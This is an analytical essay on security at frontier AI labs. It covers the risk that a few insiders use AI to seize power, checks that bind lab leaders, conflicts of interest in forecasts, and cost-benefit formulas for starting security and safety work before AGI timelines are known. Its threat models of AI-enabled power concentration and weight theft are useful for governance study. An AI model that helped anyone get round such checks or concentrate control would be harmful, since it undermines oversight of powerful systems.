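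Strict limits on who can access a lab's weights and methods make theft harder, but they also leave a few people in control of a very powerful technology, with few others able to see what they do. Someone who wants to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey. If AI could do much of that work, a small group might need far fewer accomplices. Moving the project from a company to the government would change who is in the group, but it wouldn't remove the danger.

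Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several limits on a government project, besides the independent board and emergency stop. She wants staff to have a formal way to dissent that leads to a decision instead of just a record of the complaint. A representative could argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous. She would also extend legal protection to any whistleblower who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

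Warnings about dangerous abilities would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk, making it harder for any one of them to suppress the warnings. This proposal is based on a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, that system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project would also have a plan for responding if its own members tried to seize power.

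Some security measures also limit the power of a lab's leaders, provided that they apply to those leaders. If nobody can copy the weights or change a model's training without a second person's approval, the chief executive cannot do so secretly either. Independent logs of how leaders use the best model would also help. The danger is greatest when the person who sets the security rules can also grant exceptions to them.

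### Who gains from the alarm?

Aschenbrenner's fund invests in AI, so he could profit if readers of his essays came to expect rapid progress. Some readers who accepted much of his forecast disliked that he presented it as the private knowledge of a small group who could still get rich. Others replied that a small group might in fact have this knowledge and the chance to get rich.

The labs also stand to gain, because strict rules can keep out competitors. If good security cost $500 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on security, while a lab with $1 billion would spend half. Anthropic's proposed law would exempt most small companies, but it would still burden a company just above the threshold more than it would Anthropic.

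An interest makes someone's word weaker evidence, but it does not make the claim less likely. Let *p* be the chance that a person would make a claim if it were true, and *q* the chance that they would make it if it were false. Hearing the claim should change a listener's odds that it is true by the ratio of the two:

*odds after* = *odds before* × *p*/*q*

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2028, and then hears an investor predict it. If the investor would make that prediction 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise the estimate only to about 33%. The same prediction from a disinterested expert, who would make it 90% of the time when it was true but only 20% of the time when it was false, should raise the estimate to about 66%. The investor's prediction is weak evidence for AGI by 2028, but it gives the listener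 no reason to go below 30%.

The remedy is to look for evidence that does not depend on the investor. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and a jury heard the evidence against Linwei Ding. Admissions against the speaker's interest also deserve extra weight, such as Anthropic's statement that its defences are not meant to stop the most capable states. Arguments against urgency need the same care. Jensen Huang, who opposed coordinated pacing, sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja defended deterrence in a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his organisation funds.

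Aschenbrenner's financial interest also gives readers more reason to doubt his forecast than his security advice, because isolated data centres and government control could easily reduce the profits of the AI companies his fund was set up to invest in.

### Which objections apply to ordinary security?

These objections have much less force against a lab that logs access to its weights than against a secret national project.

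| Objection | Basic measures, up to about SL3 | Strict isolation, SL4 and SL5 | A national race or secret project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating AGI as a national contest blocks cooperation | Hardly applies | Applies if governments justify it as a way to win | Applies fully |
| Rivals will hurry | Hardly applies | Applies somewhat, because rivals can see less | Applies fully |
| Rivals will attack what they cannot disrupt quietly | Hardly applies | Applies if the design also blocks sabotage | Applies fully |
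| Outsiders cannot check for danger | Applies if confidentiality rules are vague | Applies unless evaluators work inside | Applies most strongly |
| A few people gain too much power | Applies a little | Applies unless the rules bind leaders too | Applies most strongly |

The critic who used Sears's theory accepted that better cyber-security and limits on the spread of model weights could be useful. He or she thought governments could pursue both through ordinary politics, without treating AI as a matter of national survival. People who disagree sharply about a race with China, such as Aschenbrenner, this critic, and Hendrycks and colleagues, can therefore support the same basic protections.

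The loss of scrutiny is the main exception, because it can begin with an ordinary confidentiality policy. OpenAI was a private company, not part of a national project, when it dismissed the three researchers. A lab could reduce this harm quickly by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators, whom to ask for an exception, and how to appeal an accusation of breaking the rules.

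## How much should be spent before the timeline is known?

A lab can write clear confidentiality rules without forecasting when AGI will arrive. Deciding whether to start a construction project that takes several years is harder, because much of the project's value depends on finishing in time. Although nobody knows the date, a lab can roughly estimate the value of starting early.

### When does waiting do harm?

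If a protection takes *L* years to build and AGI arrives after *T* years, waiting *d* years to start matters only if *T* falls between *L* and *L* + *d*. If AGI comes sooner, the lab is too late either way, and if it comes later, the lab is ready either way. Writing *F*(*t*) for the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years, the delay adds

*added risk* = *F*(*L* + *d*) − *F*(*L*)

Suppose a security project takes three years, and the chance of AGI is 25% within three years and 45% within five. Waiting two years to start raises the chance that the lab is unready by 20 percentage points, from 25% to 45%. In the other 80% of cases, the delay does not affect whether the lab is ready.

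An early start pays when

*added risk* × *harm averted* > *extra cost of starting now*

Spending early usually adds much less than the project's full price, because a lab that waits will probably still have to pay for it. For a $10 billion project, spending the money two years early costs about $0.9 billion in interest at 5% a year. If a fifth of the early work goes out of date and has to be redone, that adds $2 billion, bringing the extra cost to about $3 billion.

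The harm averted is the average damage the protection would prevent if it were ready when AGI arrived. If a theft would do $200 billion of damage and the protection cuts the chance of one from 30% to 10%, the harm averted is $40 billion. Multiplying that by the added risk of 20 percentage points gives $8 billion, so the lab should start now. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision doesn't require a precise forecast. With these costs, starting early is worthwhile whenever the added risk is above 7.5 points, so someone who estimates it at 10 points and someone who estimates it at 30 should both start now.

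### Very short timelines favour quick measures

It might seem that the sooner someone expects AGI, the more they should want to start every project at once. The formula gives a different answer, as these three invented forecasts show:

| | Long timeline | Middle timeline | Very short timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within one year | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Within three years | 5% | 25% | 80% |
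| Within five years | 10% | 45% | 90% |
| Risk added by delaying a one-year project by two years | 4 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| Risk added by delaying a three-year project by two years | 5 points | 20 points | 10 points |

On the very short timeline, a three-year project will probably finish too late no matter when the lab starts. Delaying it therefore adds less risk than on the middle timeline, while the quick project becomes far more urgent.

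The case for a long project is strongest when AGI is likely to arrive just after the lab could finish. If a five-year project could start now, delaying it by two years would matter most to someone who expects AGI in 2032 or 2033. Someone who is sure AGI will arrive in 2027 should put the money into measures that take a year or less. Coordinated pacing would change this, because if governments held AI back until security was ready, as Amodei has proposed, every year of early work could shorten the wait.

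### What does the formula leave out?

The formula treats a late protection as worthless, but a lab with AGI will go on to build more valuable models that also need guarding. If AGI arrives in two years, a lab that starts its three-year project now is exposed for one year, while a lab that waits two years is exposed for three. Counting the time without protection, the delay adds

*added exposure* = ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*, from *L* to *L* + *d*

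Between the two finishing dates, only the early starter has protection, which matters if AGI already exists. The probability of that at time *t* is *F*(*t*). On the middle timeline it rises from 25% to 45% over the two years. If the rise is steady, the average is 35%, which gives the late starter 0.7 more years of expected exposure. On the very short timeline the difference is 1.7 years, so by this measure a very short timeline strengthens the case for the long project.

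The better measure depends on how quickly the damage happens. If a rival steals an automated researcher and reaches superintelligence within months, protection that arrives two years later achieves little. If progress takes years, or if the main fear is terrorists stealing a later model, late protection still helps a lot.

Designs also go out of date. A building planned around today's chips may not suit the next generation, and the example allowed for this only with a guess of one fifth. On the middle timeline, there is also a 55% chance that AGI will not have arrived after five years, in which case starting early will look wasteful even if it was the right decision. After two or three such false alarms, directors and politicians may ignore the next warning. A lab can reduce this risk by publishing its probabilities instead of a single date.

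### Should safety research come early too?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a similar choice for alignment. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a lab's computing power among three uses. In the baseline, 50% goes to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers, and the lab takes 18 months to go from automating its programming to building AI that outperforms top human experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger in every later month, so knowledge gained early protects more of the period.

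In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving some computing power from customers to safety work cuts this to 51%. The ratio of safety work to customer use is highest at the start, and customers give up services worth about two months of average use. If the baseline chance is 25% instead, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share for safety sacrifices little, even before anyone knows how productive the research will be, unless the research also makes models more capable.

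These percentages follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of the real danger. The advice to spend early also depends on the assumptions. In older economic models, including one that Aschenbrenner published in 2020, a society moves resources towards safety as it gets richer. Gan gets the opposite pattern partly because danger in the model ends when the lab reaches its most advanced AI, so late research has little danger left to reduce.

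A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that labs do not always benefit from pausing earlier to do safety research. More capable models can make the research more productive, and early findings may lose value as AI changes. But the lab is unprotected while it waits. As with studying alignment years ahead, the best time depends on the kind of work. A method for finding faults in training environments may stay useful for several generations of models, but a list of one model's faults will not.

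### Buying the option first

Waiting has value because a lab may learn that it never needs the protection. In the first example, the extra cost of starting early was $3 billion, assuming the lab would build the project eventually. If there is a one-in-five chance that the lab would decide not to build after seeing two years of evidence, starting now wastes another $2 billion on average. That raises the extra cost to $5 billion and reduces the net gain from an early start from $5 billion to $3 billion.

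The lab can also do part of the work now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, compares committing at once, waiting, and paying a limited sum for a pilot. With a pilot, the firm learns something about its own operations and can still make the larger decision later, which economists call a real option.

In the security example, the first of the three years might be design work costing $200 million. A lab that does this work during the two-year wait needs only two more years to build, so it finishes in year four instead of year five. If the 20 points of added risk are spread evenly over the two years, the design work removes half of them. That is worth $4 billion, or $3.8 billion after paying for the design, compared with $3 billion from starting the whole project now. Paying for only the design work early is a good default when the stakes are uncertain, but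 if the harm averted were twice as large, starting the whole project would be the better choice, at $11 billion to $7.8 billion.

The same reasoning supports the SL5 Task Force's plan to do the slow work first and delay the rules that most disrupt research, so that a lab accepts a 10% slowdown only once it has a model worth that much protection. Nevo adds that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise that any lab that may one day need the top two levels of protection for its algorithmic insights should plan the buildings, vetting and supplier checks now, even if it will not finish them for years.

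Delaying the restrictions risks the sudden crackdown that Aschenbrenner warns about in *Situational Awareness*, but rehearsals can reduce the disruption. Anthropic's mock research environment helps by showing which work becomes impossible in isolation while there is still time to change the design.

An option is also worthless if nobody will use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the holder can credibly go ahead later, can lose only a limited amount, and will have a real choice at that point. A lab that builds an isolated data centre but will not move its models there while a rival is close behind has paid a lot for a building it does not use. It would do better to decide in advance what evidence would make it act.

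*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planners should reconsider a long timeline if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of this RAND report under the direction of its researchers.

Both may be close. If the latest trend held, METR's time horizon would pass two work weeks in spring 2027. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"). But "led" may not mean "substantially automated", and Claude itself did the grading.

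Sarma and colleagues doubt that such signs should trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many difficult benchmarks, but no single result changed policy much because people argued about what each one meant. A softer rule might hold up better when people disagree. A lab could promise that its board will meet within a month of a sign appearing and publish its decision and reasons.

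### What pays under any timeline?

Critics of urgency object that comparing costs can justify almost anything. If the harm averted is the end of civilisation, even a tiny added risk multiplied by the loss exceeds any budget. Sarma and colleagues take this objection seriously and add that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and that premature rules can entrench large companies and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and hard to measure.

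One remedy is to compare projects. If spending $3 billion on isolation would reduce risk less than spending it on alignment or vaccines, the lab or government should fund the alignment or vaccine work first, however large the possible loss. This still requires estimates of risk, but it keeps the lab or government from spending its whole budget on one frightening scenario.

Sarma and colleagues prefer to begin with measures that pay whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about safety research. Because very capable AI might plausibly arrive before 2030, its developers need an "anytime" approach that they could put in place if timelines proved short. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades, also want policies that work across many possible futures. People who expect AGI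 soon and people who doubt it can therefore agree on a good deal:

- **Protection against criminals and ordinary insiders.** These threats already exist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two lowest of their five levels for insights add little burden, and that labs can probably begin on the third now.
- **People who can test AI.** Governments need expert staff to judge a dangerous model, and also to find out that a supposed danger is exaggerated.
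- **Better measurements.** Figures on how much of their research labs have automated would help settle the argument about timelines.
- **Resilience.** Fixing software flaws faster limits the damage from a stolen model, an openly released one or an ordinary hacker.

People who expect AGI soon and those who are sceptical disagree over strict isolation and secure government data centres, which are expensive and worth much less if AGI is decades away. Sarma and colleagues say that safety and security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building a way to test models too early. That argument is convincing for testing, which is fairly cheap, but it is not enough to justify data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, where the size of the added risk matters. Design studies are a reasonable compromise, since a sceptic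 loses little if they prove unnecessary.

### Why might companies spend too little?

A company could accept this arithmetic and still wait, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in wartime. The weakness wouldn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

In the first example, starting now was worth $8 billion to society and cost $3 billion. If the company would bear a tenth of the damage from a theft, starting now is worth $0.8 billion to it, so it waits. It would start now only if it bore more than three eighths of the damage. Laws that make companies pay for the harm could close part of the gap between the company's benefit and society's, although no company can pay more than it is worth.

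The labs' published plans fit this explanation. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Losing such a model would hurt the company badly. But Nevo points out that the framework recommended only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, where most victims would be outsiders. Google DeepMind may have had other reasons, such as believing that automated research is more dangerous.

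Competition makes the problem worse. Imagine two equally advanced labs, each deciding whether to accept a 10% slowdown for the sake of security. If only one accepts, a thief can simply rob the other, so nobody gains any protection. If both accept, the protection is worth $4 billion to each. The slowdown costs a lab $1 billion in delayed products, and a lab that slows down alone also loses $5 billion of sales to its rival. The table shows the gain or loss for each lab, in billions of dollars:

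| | Lab B accepts the slowdown | Lab B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A accepts the slowdown** | A +3, B +3 | A −6, B +5 |
| **Lab A refuses** | A +5, B −6 | A 0, B 0 |

Labs A and B each do better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get nothing. If both had accepted, each would have gained $3 billion. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. With a penalty of more than $2 billion for refusing, each lab would do better by accepting whenever the other did.

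The remedy depends on how much a lab loses in sales by going first. If it lost only $2 billion, a lab would earn $2 billion by refusing while the other accepted, but $3 billion by accepting too. Each lab would then be willing to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and outside inspectors might be enough without a penalty. Anthropic's policy is to try to follow industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that its rivals are doing so, which makes sense in this situation.

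Anthropic's behaviour suggests that a lab can go first, though at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in October that Anthropic would take no step to slow down alone except admitting outside evaluators. In the filing, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Yet a month later, Anthropic chose on its own to delay its next main training run, though only by six weeks.

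### What do the labs spend?

No frontier lab appears to publish its security budget. The available figures mostly concern safety research, and they measure computing power instead of money. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed several measures, including how it divides its computing power. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the single week from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家 notes that Anthropic also cautions that the share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

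Gan cites two more ambitious targets. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. A lab's computing power grows quickly, so the promised amount soon becomes a smaller share of the total. If OpenAI's total had since grown tenfold, that share would be only 2%. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is much lower, but it is a share of computing power rather than money, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

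Gan also cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power was for purposes other than serving paying customers. At that level, according to Gan's model, extra computing power for safety should come from capability research, even though this delays better models.

The closest thing to a published figure for security spending comes from Anthropic's effort this spring, which took 25 to 38 person-years of engineering. At $1 million per person-year, a high assumption for many firms, the total would be at most $38 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the labour would have cost about 0.2% of one quarter's revenue, though the greater sacrifice was the product work those engineers postponed.

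The strongest protection would cost much more. Suppose highly secure data centres cost $30 billion, which is within the "tens of billions" Nevo gives for his government programme. That is less than 4% of the roughly $800 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power, but nearly a quarter of the $131 billion it holds. Anthropic could probably pay for a share of such sites, especially if some replaced data centres it would have built anyway. It has much less reason to pay for all of them, because its rivals and the public would receive a large part of the benefit.
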